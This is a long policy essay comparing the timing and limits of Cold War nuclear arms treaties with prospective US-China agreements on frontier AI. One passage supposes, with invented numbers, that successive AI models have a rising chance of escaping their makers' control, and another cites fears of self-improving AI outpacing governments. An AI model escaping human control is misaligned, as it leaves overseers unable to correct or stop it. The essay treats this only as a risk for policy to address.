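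Military and scientific institutions also wanted to keep testing. According to the National Security Archive, Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials argued that the United States had to test to stay ahead, although Eisenhower himself was interested in a halt. These institutional interests certainly delayed a test ban, but they were at least as large in 1972 and 1987, when presidents signed limits anyway. They seem to explain what the treaties left out better than they explain the treaties' timing. The 1963 ban, for instance, let the weapons laboratories keep testing underground.

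Fear partly explains the timing, since the hotline and the test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year. But people were also afraid in 1946, when Baruch opened his speech by offering a choice "between the quick and the dead" and said that terror had never stopped anyone from using a weapon. The later arsenals made it certain that neither side could escape the danger. In 1946 the United States could still hope to keep its nuclear monopoly for several years, and the Soviet Union could hope to end it.

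*Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) offers a more general explanation of why states usually limit weapons they already have instead of weapons they might build. Canfil argues that states keep new technology secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but the secrecy also prevents them from judging who is ahead and by how much. By the time the leading state learns how close its rival is, the weapon is already emerging or in service. Early control appeals only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its lead will be short.

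A small example with invented numbers shows why the expected length of the lead matters. Suppose a new weapon is worth 10 points a year to a country that has it alone, and costs each country 2 points a year once both have it. Over 20 years, a lead of *L* years is worth

10*L* − 2(20 − *L*) = 12*L* − 40

If an early ban is worth zero, building the weapon is better than the ban only if the lead lasts longer than about three years and four months. A government that expects a six-year lead thinks it will gain 32 points. If the lead turns out to be three years, roughly the interval between the American and Soviet two-stage tests, it loses 4 points and learns only after building the weapon that the ban would have been better.

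Canfil's account explains more of the record than the others because it covers why both leaders and followers keep building. The leader expects to stay ahead and the follower expects to catch up. One of them must be wrong, but secrecy allows both to keep their expectations. The other explanations are still needed, because Stalin wanted a bomb however long the American lead was, and the 1972 missile limits would have been much harder to sign without satellites.

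Governments also did not know how useful the new weapons would be in war or diplomacy. This uncertainty can make a ban easier to agree on. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Weapon Technology Limitation, 1874-2021* covers one early restriction, a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons that governments agreed to at The Hague in 1899. When diplomats renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft had begun to look useful, and France and Germany did not sign.

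### Bans that came before the weapons

The superpowers did agree to ban some weapons before anyone had deployed them.

| Treaty | What it ruled out | What the two powers used instead |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases and nuclear explosions in Antarctica | Bases and test sites elsewhere |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Weapons of mass destruction in orbit | Missiles on land and in submarines |
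| Seabed Treaty, 1971 | Nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed more than 12 miles from shore | Missile submarines |

The last column suggests that these agreements were easy to sign because each power gave up only ways of attacking that it could replace with something better. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times and is harder to control than a missile in a silo. A launcher fixed to the seabed can't move, while a submarine can.

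From 1969 the Soviet Union deployed a close substitute for the orbital bomb, a missile that could put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it completed a circuit. American officials decided that this did not break the treaty.

The Antarctic Treaty mattered more as a precedent than as a restriction. *Antarctic arms control as past precedent* finds that American officials first regarded the treaty as an isolated case, but some of them soon saw uses for it elsewhere. The treaty let any member send observers to any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted this in 1959, but in 1962 it would allow only three inspections a year on its own territory. This contrast fits Coe and Vaynman's theory well, because observers in Antarctica could not learn anything that would help an attack on the Soviet Union.

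MIRVs are a better test of whether such bans can stop a weapon that a government badly wants. In April 1970, two months before the first American MIRVs entered service, the two sides exchanged proposals for a ban, each on terms the other was almost certain to refuse. The American proposal prohibited tests and deployment, and required inspectors on Soviet soil. Since the Americans had already tested their system, the Soviet Union would never have caught up. The Soviet proposal prohibited production and deployment but allowed tests, so the Soviet Union could have caught up while the Americans kept their finished weapon in storage.

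The ABM Treaty is a partial exception, since both governments had wanted missile defences, but neither had one that worked. So it is largely true that early bans succeeded because nobody much wanted the weapons. Such bans are still useful, because a weapon that nobody wants in 1967 may have a budget, a factory and a group of senators behind it by 1977, and a treaty signed in time makes it harder for that support to develop. Canfil studied two little-known cases of early control, weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and collected data on anticipatory agreements going back to 1850. CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, finds a mixed record for limits on new weapons, but notes that weapons already in wide use are also hard to limit. If that is right, the best time to act is the fairly short period when governments can see what a weapon might do but do not yet depend on it.

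### Which explanations carry over to AI

The follower's reluctance carries over almost unchanged, since a freeze would leave China behind as it would have left the Soviet Union.

Missiles became easier to count as satellites improved, whereas dangerous AI training runs may become harder to find as they need fewer chips. Inspectors' tools should also improve, so this is not certain. But a government that waits for AI to become easy to inspect, as silos did, could wait too long.

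The institutional interests opposed to limits are stronger in AI than they were in nuclear weapons. Warheads earned no revenue, and in the late 1960s the cost of missile defence helped persuade Congress to favour a limit. AI companies sell their products, and their shareholders would lose money if a treaty stopped the companies from selling better ones. But several people who run AI laboratories have asked for some way to slow down, which Lewis Strauss never did as chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

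Uncertainty about what the technology is worth also applies to AI, and it is greater than it was for the hydrogen bomb. Physicists could estimate the bomb's power before testing it, but nobody can reliably calculate what a model will be able to do before training it. In the example above, an eight-month American lead is far too short to make building worthwhile (the value is about −32), but the value would be 200 if the United States could turn that lead into permanent dominance. Governments that disagree about what a lead is worth will disagree about whether to stop, even if both understand the danger perfectly.

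It is harder to say whether fear will help bring about limits on AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that without a shared understanding of the risks, work on safeguards may lack the urgency to keep up with the technology. The experience of 1946 suggests that fear of a future danger is not enough when each side still hopes to come out ahead. Fear after a disaster might be enough, but the limits would come too late to prevent some of the harm.

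### Anticipatory arms control

Some arms control specialists want to reverse the old sequence by seeking restraint before armed forces are using a technology. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue that AI laboratories can now change global security faster than states and international organisations can write rules. They are particularly concerned about how companies release advanced models, because this can affect the risk from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

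*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes a new initiative that would bring together governments, AI companies, security experts and researchers concerned with human survival to shape the technology before today's choices limit what anyone can do later. Mount's *Anticipatory Arms Control* (2016) had already used the term "anticipatory arms control" when relations between the United States and Russia were at their worst since the Cold War.

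Companies took no part in the arms control discussions of 1946 or 1952, but including them in AI negotiations makes sense because they decide what to train and when to release it. Including them also avoids some delay, since a laboratory can change a release plan in a week. But the companies compete with one another, and they will more readily accept limits on things they did not plan to sell. The early bans on orbital and seabed weapons similarly covered weapons that neither country planned to deploy. A better test of including companies would be a limit on something they are racing to build, such as AI that can do most AI research without people.

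### Ferguson's case for talks now

The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, accepts that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China should negotiate while it is still behind. In his view, China's lag exposes it to an American attack, and talks could reduce that danger. He compares the present to the years between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had the bomb. His main evidence is Mythos, the Anthropic model that finds security flaws. In June 2026, he thought the United States would have such a model for at least six months before China did.

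He worries that Beijing will act before the United States can use its advantage. China might, for example, claim the right to collect customs duties on goods going to Taiwan, and so gain control of the island's chip factories without an invasion. He therefore wants Washington to restrain itself as well. The two countries would use their shared dominance of advanced AI to stop others from getting models as capable as Mythos, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons in the late 1960s. At home, he wants American companies to make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

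Ferguson's comparison weakens part of his advice. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union was behind and exposed to attack, just as he says China is now, and it responded by building a bomb as fast as it could. He would reply that Truman's restraint made the American monopoly less frightening than the Trump administration's pursuit of "global AI dominance". That may be true, but greater fear could also make China hurry, as in his own Taiwan scenario.

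His non-proliferation proposal has better support, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not depend on first reaching parity. A deal to keep the most dangerous models away from third parties would require less of China than a freeze would. It would also do little to slow the two countries building those models.

### When the build-up produces the danger

The superpowers survived their delay in setting limits. They could build thousands of warheads and then decide, because of fear or cost, to build fewer. Barring accident or theft, a stored warhead does nothing until someone orders its use, and governments can also dismantle it. Ferguson puts today's world total at about 12,300 warheads, less than a fifth of the two superpowers' combined stock in 1986.

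With AI, it may not be possible to build first and negotiate limits later. If the danger is a system that its makers cannot control, the build-up ends when that system arrives, and there may be no time afterwards to negotiate. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 people, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a statement on this. *More Than 1200 AI Experts Call for Framework to Manage Pace* reports that they fear AI could improve itself through automated research, in cycles too fast for governments to assess.

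Suppose the next generation of models has a 1% chance of escaping control, and the chance doubles with each generation after that. If the two countries stop after two generations, the total risk is about 3%. If they stop after five, it is about 28%, and about half of that comes from the fifth generation. These numbers are invented, but whenever risk grows this way, the evidence that would persuade both governments arrives at about the same time as the harm. A near miss could provide an earlier warning, as the Cuban missile crisis did, but governments cannot count on one.

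AI developers would also have less time for safety work just before powerful AI arrives than people tend to assume. Hatz describes Toby Ord's argument against plans to leave the work until then. Key ideas leaked even from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, despite its tight secrecy, so Ord argues that rival AI teams would be close behind the leader, which would have almost no time to spend on safety.

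An early limit would not necessarily be a good one. Negotiators in 1946 thought about uranium and bombs, and a treaty written then would not have covered missiles with ten warheads. An AI treaty signed now could cap the wrong quantity or forbid useful work that turns out to be harmless. Baruch's plan would have addressed this problem by keeping the line between dangerous and safe activities open to constant re-examination as knowledge changed. An early AI limit would need the same provision, along with a quick way to agree on changes. Waiting is the better choice only if AI's dangers become apparent in time for governments to act, and in a form they can reverse. People who expect a rapid, self-reinforcing advance have good reason to doubt both conditions.

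### Evidence that would decide the matter

Soviet records from 1952 could show whether Stalin's government ever considered forgoing a hydrogen bomb. If it had told its scientists to continue whatever the Americans did, the missed opportunity Bundy described was probably not real. Records on orbital and seabed weapons could show whether a Soviet or American armed service pressed hard for either weapon and lost. If one did, early bans could stop weapons that a military wanted.

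For AI, the strongest evidence would be an agreement to limit a system that neither country has and both want. The United States and China could promise not to let AI run its own research without human approval at each stage, or not to begin a training run ten times larger than any so far. Neither promise would limit existing models, just as Bush's proposal would not have limited existing atomic bombs. If the two governments refused even when good monitoring was available, they would be treating AI much as the United States and the Soviet Union treated the hydrogen bomb. An agreement would be stronger evidence if companies in both countries had already ordered the chips for such a system.

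## How long treaties took, set against the pace of AI

Even if Washington and Beijing both wanted an early limit on AI, they might still be negotiating when companies finished building the systems it would cover. The seven main nuclear treaties took a median of 57 months from the opening of talks to signature.

| Agreement | Talks opened | Signed | Months of talks | Months from signature to entry into force | How long it lasted |
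|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 57 | 2 | Still in force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | 34 | 20 | Still in force |
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | 30 | 4 | Interim Agreement 5 years, ABM Treaty almost 30 |
| SALT II | November 1972 | June 1979 | 79 | Never in force | Both sides pledged to observe it; Reagan dropped it in 1986 |
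| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | 72 | 6 | 31 years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | 109 | 40 | 15 years |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | 11 | 10 | 15 years |

Most of the later signing and expiry dates come from the Arms Control Association. The starting dates involve some judgement. The test ban talks began in 1958 with the aim of banning all tests, and the negotiators wrote the final, narrower text in ten days. The Non-Proliferation Treaty row starts when the United States presented its first draft, although diplomats had discussed the idea for years. SALT I would look much slower if the count began with Johnson's freeze proposal of January 1964, 100 months before Nixon and Brezhnev signed.

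### Where the months went

Drafting took up little of this time. In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which would not require inspectors. Moscow had just resumed such tests and refused. Kimball and Boese recount in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that Khrushchev accepted much the same idea 22 months later, in July 1963. By then the American and Soviet governments had been through the Cuban missile crisis and faced public anger about fallout from a record 178 nuclear tests in 1962. *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* also credits the years of discussion with narrowing the disagreements before the final meeting.

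Definitions took longer when the two sides tried to limit their main weapons. Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control* describes wide differences in the early SALT sessions over what counted as "strategic". Moscow wanted to include American aircraft in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, but Washington wanted to count only weapons of intercontinental range. This was hard to settle because the United States had allies overseas to defend, while the Soviet Union's allies were its neighbours. SALT II had similar problems. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the main numbers after 24 months, but their governments needed another 55 months to settle the rest, including how to treat cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber that might have been able to reach the United States.

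Verification required much work inside each government. In July 1969 the United States created a Verification Panel to judge whether it could monitor Soviet compliance. The panel became the main forum for technical questions and met nearly fifty times during SALT I, according to the U.S. State Department.

US allies slowed negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. West Germany, Italy and others already accepted inspections from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, and did not want the International Atomic Energy Agency to displace it. When the superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, they left the article on inspections blank, and they did not fill it in until January 1968.

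SALT I shows how a crisis and an election can together delay talks. On August 20, 1968, Kosygin proposed that delegations begin talks in Geneva on September 30. Warsaw Pact forces invaded Czechoslovakia the same day. Johnson kept trying to arrange a summit. After Nixon won the November election, the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, warned that a Nixon team might need a year to get ready. According to the U.S. State Department, Nixon told Moscow that he opposed holding a summit before he took office.

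Clifford was about right. On the day of Nixon's inauguration, Moscow said it was willing to talk, but Nixon first ordered a long policy review, according to Russian Life (2007). In June his government offered to start at the end of July, according to the Office of the Historian's *15. Editorial Note*. The talks opened on November 17, 1969, more than 13 months after the date Kosygin had proposed. That year, the Soviet Union added about 140 land-based missiles.

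Treaties also faced delays after they were signed. Carter asked the Senate to set SALT II aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The Soviet Union broke up five months after signing START I, and the treaty could not take effect until Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on their soil. START II, signed in 1993, never took effect. Both legislatures approved it, but the Russian parliament attached conditions that the US Senate did not meet.

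Negotiators therefore spent much of the time waiting for their governments to want the same thing, or for a crisis or election to pass. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* likewise finds that progress depended on the wider US–Soviet relationship and quickened as the Cold War ended. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since willing governments can work much faster than the median suggests. But American and Chinese negotiators would face the same kinds of interruptions, most obviously over Taiwan.

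### Why New START took 11 months

New START was the only treaty in the table that Washington and Moscow began negotiating and signed within a year. START I was due to expire in December 2009, which gave the negotiators a deadline, though they missed it by four months. The old treaty also gave them a text to work from. They kept parts of its verification system and simplified others, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Many of the negotiators were also experienced. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side, had worked on START I, and both delegations included people who had carried out inspections under it.

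They also avoided several difficult subjects. The treaty did not restrict new types of missile, so the two sides needed to exchange much less data from flight tests. They mentioned missile defence in the preamble but put no real limit on it. They counted each bomber as one warhead, although a bomber could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found none to count.

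Inspections under START I stopped when it expired, and New START did not take effect until 14 months later.

New START drew on START I, but a first AI treaty would have no predecessor. Negotiators would have to decide from scratch what counts as a training run, whether several smaller runs count as one, and how to treat chips that a company rents abroad. New START's 11 months of negotiation are therefore a poor guide to how long a first AI agreement would take, though a reasonable guide for a second one.

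### New START's expiry and what followed

New START allowed a single extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. In September 2025, Vladimir Putin proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a year after the treaty ended. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Trump called this a "good idea" but that his government never formally replied. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

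No binding limit has replaced it. Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026) had warned that its expiry would leave the two countries with neither legal limits on their strategic forces nor talks on new ones for the first time since the early 1970s. They also lost their exchanges of information and a regular forum for settling disputes, and NTI fears this will encourage each to plan for the worst. The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Liang adds that the two sides reportedly discussed a six-month understanding, which American officials did not confirm.

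A replacement does not look close. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman said talks were overdue and would need "very lengthy, painstaking expert negotiations" (AsiaOne, *Kremlin says Russia-US arms control talks should have resumed 'yesterday'*, 2026). On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. Their statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). However, Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China negotiates, which might be a change of policy or just a courtesy to his guests.

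The world also changed a good deal during New START's 15 years. Bloomberg Government's *End of US-Russia Nuclear Pact Inspires Limits on New Weapons* (2026) quotes Senator Roger Wicker as saying the treaty came from "a bygone era", and reports growing agreement in Washington that a new treaty must cover Russia's new types of weapon and China's expanding arsenal. An AI treaty with fixed terms could be out of date much sooner.

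### How far AI moves during a negotiation

The best-known measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then estimates the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An update in January 2026 put the doubling time since 2023 at a little over four months, close to McGuire's figure for AI capability.

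SALT I took 30 months to negotiate. In that time, a measure that doubles every four months would grow by a factor of 2^(30/4), or about 180.

| Length of talks | Growth if the measure doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months (New START) | 3-fold | 7-fold |
| 30 months (SALT I) | 20-fold | 180-fold |
| 57 months (the median) | 280-fold | 19,000-fold |

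Suppose that when talks begin, the best models can complete tasks that take a person eight hours. After 30 months, they could complete tasks that take a person about four weeks if progress followed the slower rate, or 36 weeks if it followed the faster one. During SALT I, by contrast, the number of Soviet land-based missiles rose by only about half, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

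But a model that can do tasks 180 times as long is not 180 times as useful or as dangerous. METR's main measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time. In the 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about a fifth as long. The tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike much real work. The growth may not continue, and the 19,000-fold figure mostly shows how quickly compound growth becomes impossible to predict.

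The measure also doesn't measure the balance between two countries. If American and Chinese models both improve 180-fold during the talks, the ratio between them stays the same. A treaty meant to preserve that balance might still work, but one meant to keep both countries from reaching some dangerous capability would come too late.

By the time two governments agree to restrict an AI capability, thousands of companies and criminal groups might be able to afford it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $600,000 when talks open would cost about $1,000 if they end 30 months later, a drop of about 600-fold (13^2.5).

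The latest forecasts leave even less time. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed its development. It gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would outperform leading experts at almost everything. If talks opened in January 2027 and moved as fast as New START, the two sides would sign in late November 2027 and the treaty would take effect in September 2028. At SALT I's pace, they would sign in July 2029.

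These forecasts could easily be wrong. The group had previously expected such AI researchers considerably later, and after one revision that large it may make another. The forecast rests mainly on an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at a single company. If the forecast is five years too early, a negotiation as long as SALT I could finish in time. Governments don't know whether it is, so they have good reason to look for faster kinds of agreement even if they doubt the forecast.

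### Faster kinds of agreement

An executive agreement would avoid the two-thirds vote that a treaty needs in the US Senate. New START took 21 months from first talks to entry into force, and about half of that was spent waiting for approval after signature. SALT I's missile limits were an executive agreement, but a 1961 law still required Nixon to get approval from both houses of Congress for any agreement limiting American armaments. It isn't clear whether that law would cover commercial AI. Either way, Washington might need new legislation to bind American companies, which could take up the time saved. A later president could also abandon an executive agreement more easily than a treaty.

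Parallel pledges are faster still. On September 27, 1991, George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw almost all of its short-range nuclear weapons from deployment. Gorbachev answered with similar pledges eight days later. The United States eventually withdrew an estimated 5,000 warheads and the Soviet side 13,000, according to the Arms Control Association, which adds that serious doubts remain about whether Russia did everything it had promised. Neither side had agreed to inspections. Trump and Xi could likewise each forbid training runs above a certain size for as long as the other did. They could do it within days if both had the legal power, but each government would have to rely on its own intelligence to detect cheating.

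The two governments could also sign a framework and adjust its thresholds later as training methods improve. If developers needed only a third as much compute each year for the same capability, a ceiling of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 6 × 10^24 after 30 months to give the same protection. The parties could write a schedule of reductions into the agreement or let a technical committee change the number. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows its members to vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without a new round of ratification.

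In a committee of two, each government has a veto, so the default decides what happens when they disagree. If the old ceiling stays in place, a government that wants weaker limits only has to stall. If the ceiling falls automatically unless both agree to stop it, the government that wants strong limits has the advantage. Agreeing on the default could therefore take as long as agreeing on the first ceiling. In SALT II, the details took more than twice as long to negotiate as the framework.

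An automatic expiry date would help with obsolete terms, and the parties could still choose to observe the limits after it passed. The Interim Agreement had a five-year term, and just before it expired both governments said they would go on honouring it while they negotiated SALT II, according to Global Zero's *From SALT to START*. A one-year AI agreement could work the same way. A government that feared getting stuck with a bad limit would risk less by signing, but each side would also have a regular opportunity to leave.

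Limits on chips and data centres would go out of date more slowly than limits on capability, because factories and power stations take years to build. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because if the compute used in frontier training grows fourfold a year, as in the earlier calculations, it still grows 32-fold in 30 months. A cap on installed chips would slow that growth, though each chip would do more as software improved. The cap would mainly give governments more time to agree on something better.

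The most promising remedy is to write the text before anyone is ready to sign it. The United States and Britain presented a draft of a limited test ban in August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, and their negotiators had it to work from in Moscow the following July. American and Chinese experts could agree on definitions, sample inspection rules and a list of possible ceilings, and leave the numbers blank. This takes little effort and commits nobody. The main risk is that the next crisis will involve a problem the draft doesn't cover, such as stolen models instead of large training runs, so the experts would need several drafts.

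### Could AI speed up the talks themselves?

AI could do some of the work that occupied the Verification Panel. It could compare thousands of possible treaty terms, look for loopholes, check that the two language versions match and estimate how each proposal would affect both sides.

How much time AI would save in negotiations depends on how that time is spent. Suppose technical work took ten of SALT I's 30 months and AI cut that to one. The talks would still have taken 21 months, and even instant technical work would have left 20. AI could not have shortened the wait for Nixon to take office or made Khrushchev accept in 1961 what he accepted in 1963. It might have helped more with SALT II, where the two leaders had settled the main numbers and much of the remaining argument was about details.

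Each government would also have to trust the AI tools it used in the negotiations. American negotiators would probably use models from companies that the treaty would restrict, and neither side would want to put its fallback positions into a system that the other might have penetrated. The two sides could jointly run an open model, but only on questions they were willing to discuss openly.

With AI, a diplomat might need only an afternoon to answer the technical arguments that worried Dobrynin in 1967, but opponents of an agreement could also use AI to produce many new objections the same day.

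## Whether small agreements led to larger ones

If a full treaty on frontier AI would take too long, Washington and Beijing could sign something small now and hope that it leads to more. John F. Kennedy presented the test ban this way on July 26, 1963, when he told Americans that a journey of a thousand miles must begin with a single step. Much larger agreements followed, and people often cite the hotline and the test ban as proof that small agreements lead to larger ones. The American and Chinese governments have so far reached only small agreements on AI, so it matters whether the 1963 agreements helped to cause the later limits or only came before them.

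### What the Cuban missile crisis contributed

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba, and for 13 days the two governments were probably closer to nuclear war than at any other time. Their leaders could hardly talk to each other. One letter from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach Kennedy. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, sent his reports home by handing them to a Western Union messenger, and *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) repeats his recollection that the embassy could only pray the man would not stop on the way.

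The ideas for the hotline and the limited test ban predated the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had proposed a fast link between heads of government in April 1962, as part of a plan for general disarmament, and a draft of the limited test ban dates from that August. After the crisis, both governments were willing to sign these measures separately from broader plans. Crises don't reliably have this effect. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Moscow resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years.

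The hotline agreement of June 20, 1963, set up a pair of teleprinters, since written messages give leaders time to think and translators less chance to make mistakes. Its first serious use came in the Six-Day War of June 1967, when Johnson and Kosygin exchanged about 20 messages that made each side's intentions clearer, including hostile ones. On June 8 Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and Johnson used the hotline to explain that American aircraft were heading towards the ship only to investigate. Two days later Kosygin used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved warships closer to the Syrian coast.

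### Nuclear tests before and after the ban

The test ban achieved what most of its supporters in the public wanted. Neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, and radioactive fallout declined. But both went on testing underground, as the Arms Control Association's yearly totals show:

| | Tests, 1945–1963 | Of these, underground | Tests, 1964–1992, all underground |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 132 | 683 |
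| Soviet Union | 221 | 2 | 494 |
| Together | 568 | 134 | 1,177 |

About two-thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after the year of the ban. The Soviet Union had to change its methods much more than the United States, which had already moved many of its tests underground.

The 1963 test ban restricted the size of explosions. A UN scientific committee estimates that all countries' atmospheric tests totaled about 440 megatons and their underground tests about 90, although there were more than three times as many underground tests. But by 1963 neither the US nor the Soviet government had much use for bigger bombs, and the small warheads later used on MIRVs (missiles carrying several warheads, each with its own target) could be tested underground.

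Kennedy also had to make concessions at home. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that he run a vigorous programme of underground tests, keep the weapons laboratories strong, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests, and improve the monitoring of Soviet tests. He agreed, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. He had therefore promised more tests to win support for a treaty whose preamble sets the goal of ending them "for all time". The two powers did not sign a ban on underground tests until 1996, and that treaty has never entered into force.

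### Article VI and the opening of missile talks

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more directly connected to the missile limits. Countries without nuclear weapons would give up the right to build them by joining, and many wanted the superpowers to give up something in return. The first American and Soviet drafts, in August 1967, mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. Mexico, Sweden and others pressed for a binding commitment, which led to Article VI, in which every party promises to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date.

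At the signing ceremony for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on July 1, 1968, President Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow would soon discuss limits on both offensive missiles and missile defences. Article VI of the treaty committed its parties to pursue negotiations on ending the nuclear arms race. The timing let both governments show that they were acting on this commitment when they asked other countries to forgo nuclear weapons. Four years later, the preambles of the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement both referred to Article VI.

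Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably did not make Moscow willing to talk. Johnson announced in March 1967 that Kosygin was ready to discuss limits on missiles, ten months before the article appeared in a draft. The treaty did give the superpowers an occasion for talks and a reason not to be seen backing out of them.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty also gave other countries a lasting right to complain, because its members hold a conference every five years to review how well everyone has kept it. For a long time these reviews had little visible effect, since the superpowers' combined stockpile kept growing until 1986. They mattered more in 1995, when the treaty would lapse unless members extended it. The members made it permanent and, alongside that, adopted a decision calling for a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Negotiators met that deadline, though they were also under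 other pressure, including worldwide protest against French tests in the Pacific.

### Two small agreements that came out of larger talks

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents was partly a by-product of the negotiations that produced the limits of 1972, not simply an earlier step toward them. The delegations at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks set up technical groups on accidents and communications, which finished their work while the main talks continued. On September 30, 1971, the two governments signed the accidents agreement and another that moved the hotline onto satellites.

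The accidents agreement requires each side to warn the other immediately of an unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. Each must also notify the other before testing a missile that will fly beyond its territory towards the other. Ruhl would like an AI version in which governments announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement addressed dangerous encounters between American and Soviet warships, which followed each other closely and sometimes tried to force each other off course. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with two Soviet ships in two days. Washington proposed talks in 1968 and Moscow accepted in 1970. Under the agreement, captains must not aim guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks, must keep clear of its formations, and must signal their intentions when manoeuvring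 nearby. The two navies signed it on May 25, 1972, the day before the missile limits were signed.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was one of the most durable agreements of the period. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones judged it a quiet success in 1985. US and Soviet naval officers met every year to review complaints, mostly out of public view, and kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had stopped most other contacts. The agreement shows that a small agreement can be worth having even if nothing larger follows from it. But it isn't evidence that small agreements lead to missile limits, because it was negotiated at the same time as the missile limits.

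### Did the small steps cause the large ones?

Some evidence suggests that small agreements helped lead to larger ones. Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation at the missile talks, had proposed a direct line to Moscow when he worked at the State Department in the 1950s. The test ban relied on each country's own instruments instead of inspectors, as the 1972 agreements later did. In September 1987 the superpowers agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow as another confidence-building measure. Three months later they signed the INF Treaty, and the centers then carried the missile and inspection notices the treaty required. Negotiators would otherwise have had to create something similar.

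People, precedents and offices from earlier agreements help governments carry out a limit they already want, but they do much less to make governments want one. Semyon Tsarapkin, who signed the hotline agreement for the Soviet Union in Geneva, dismissed Johnson's proposed missile freeze there nine months later. If the habit of agreeing had been the main cause of later agreements, 1964 should have brought progress, because the hotline agreement and the test ban were both recent. Instead, more than six years passed between the test ban and the opening of the missile talks, while the Soviet Union built up its missile forces towards parity.

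Parity does not explain everything either, and the Cold War alone can't separate its effect from that of small agreements, because by 1969 the superpowers had both rough parity and six years of such agreements. Since 1988, India and Pakistan have agreed not to attack each other's nuclear sites, to exchange lists of those sites every January, to give notice of ballistic missile tests and to report nuclear accidents. Their arsenals have also been about the same size. Outside estimates gave each about 60 warheads in 2007, the year of the accidents agreement, and about 170 to 180 in 2025. Yet they have never agreed to limit their arsenals. The case isn't a clean test, because India also has to consider China, but many small agreements and nearly equal arsenals were not enough to produce a limit there.

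Small agreements may make larger ones less likely by reducing public pressure for them. The test ban removed the fallout that had frightened parents and led to street protests. In polls cited by the historian Paul Boyer, the share of Americans who named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64% in 1959 to 16% by the mid-1960s. The ban was only part of the cause, because the Vietnam War and the end of the missile crisis also drew attention away.

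The two effects can be weighed against each other. The chance of a larger agreement is roughly the chance that both governments come to want one, times the chance that they can then work it out. Suppose these are 40% and 30% without a small agreement:

0.40 × 0.30 = 12%

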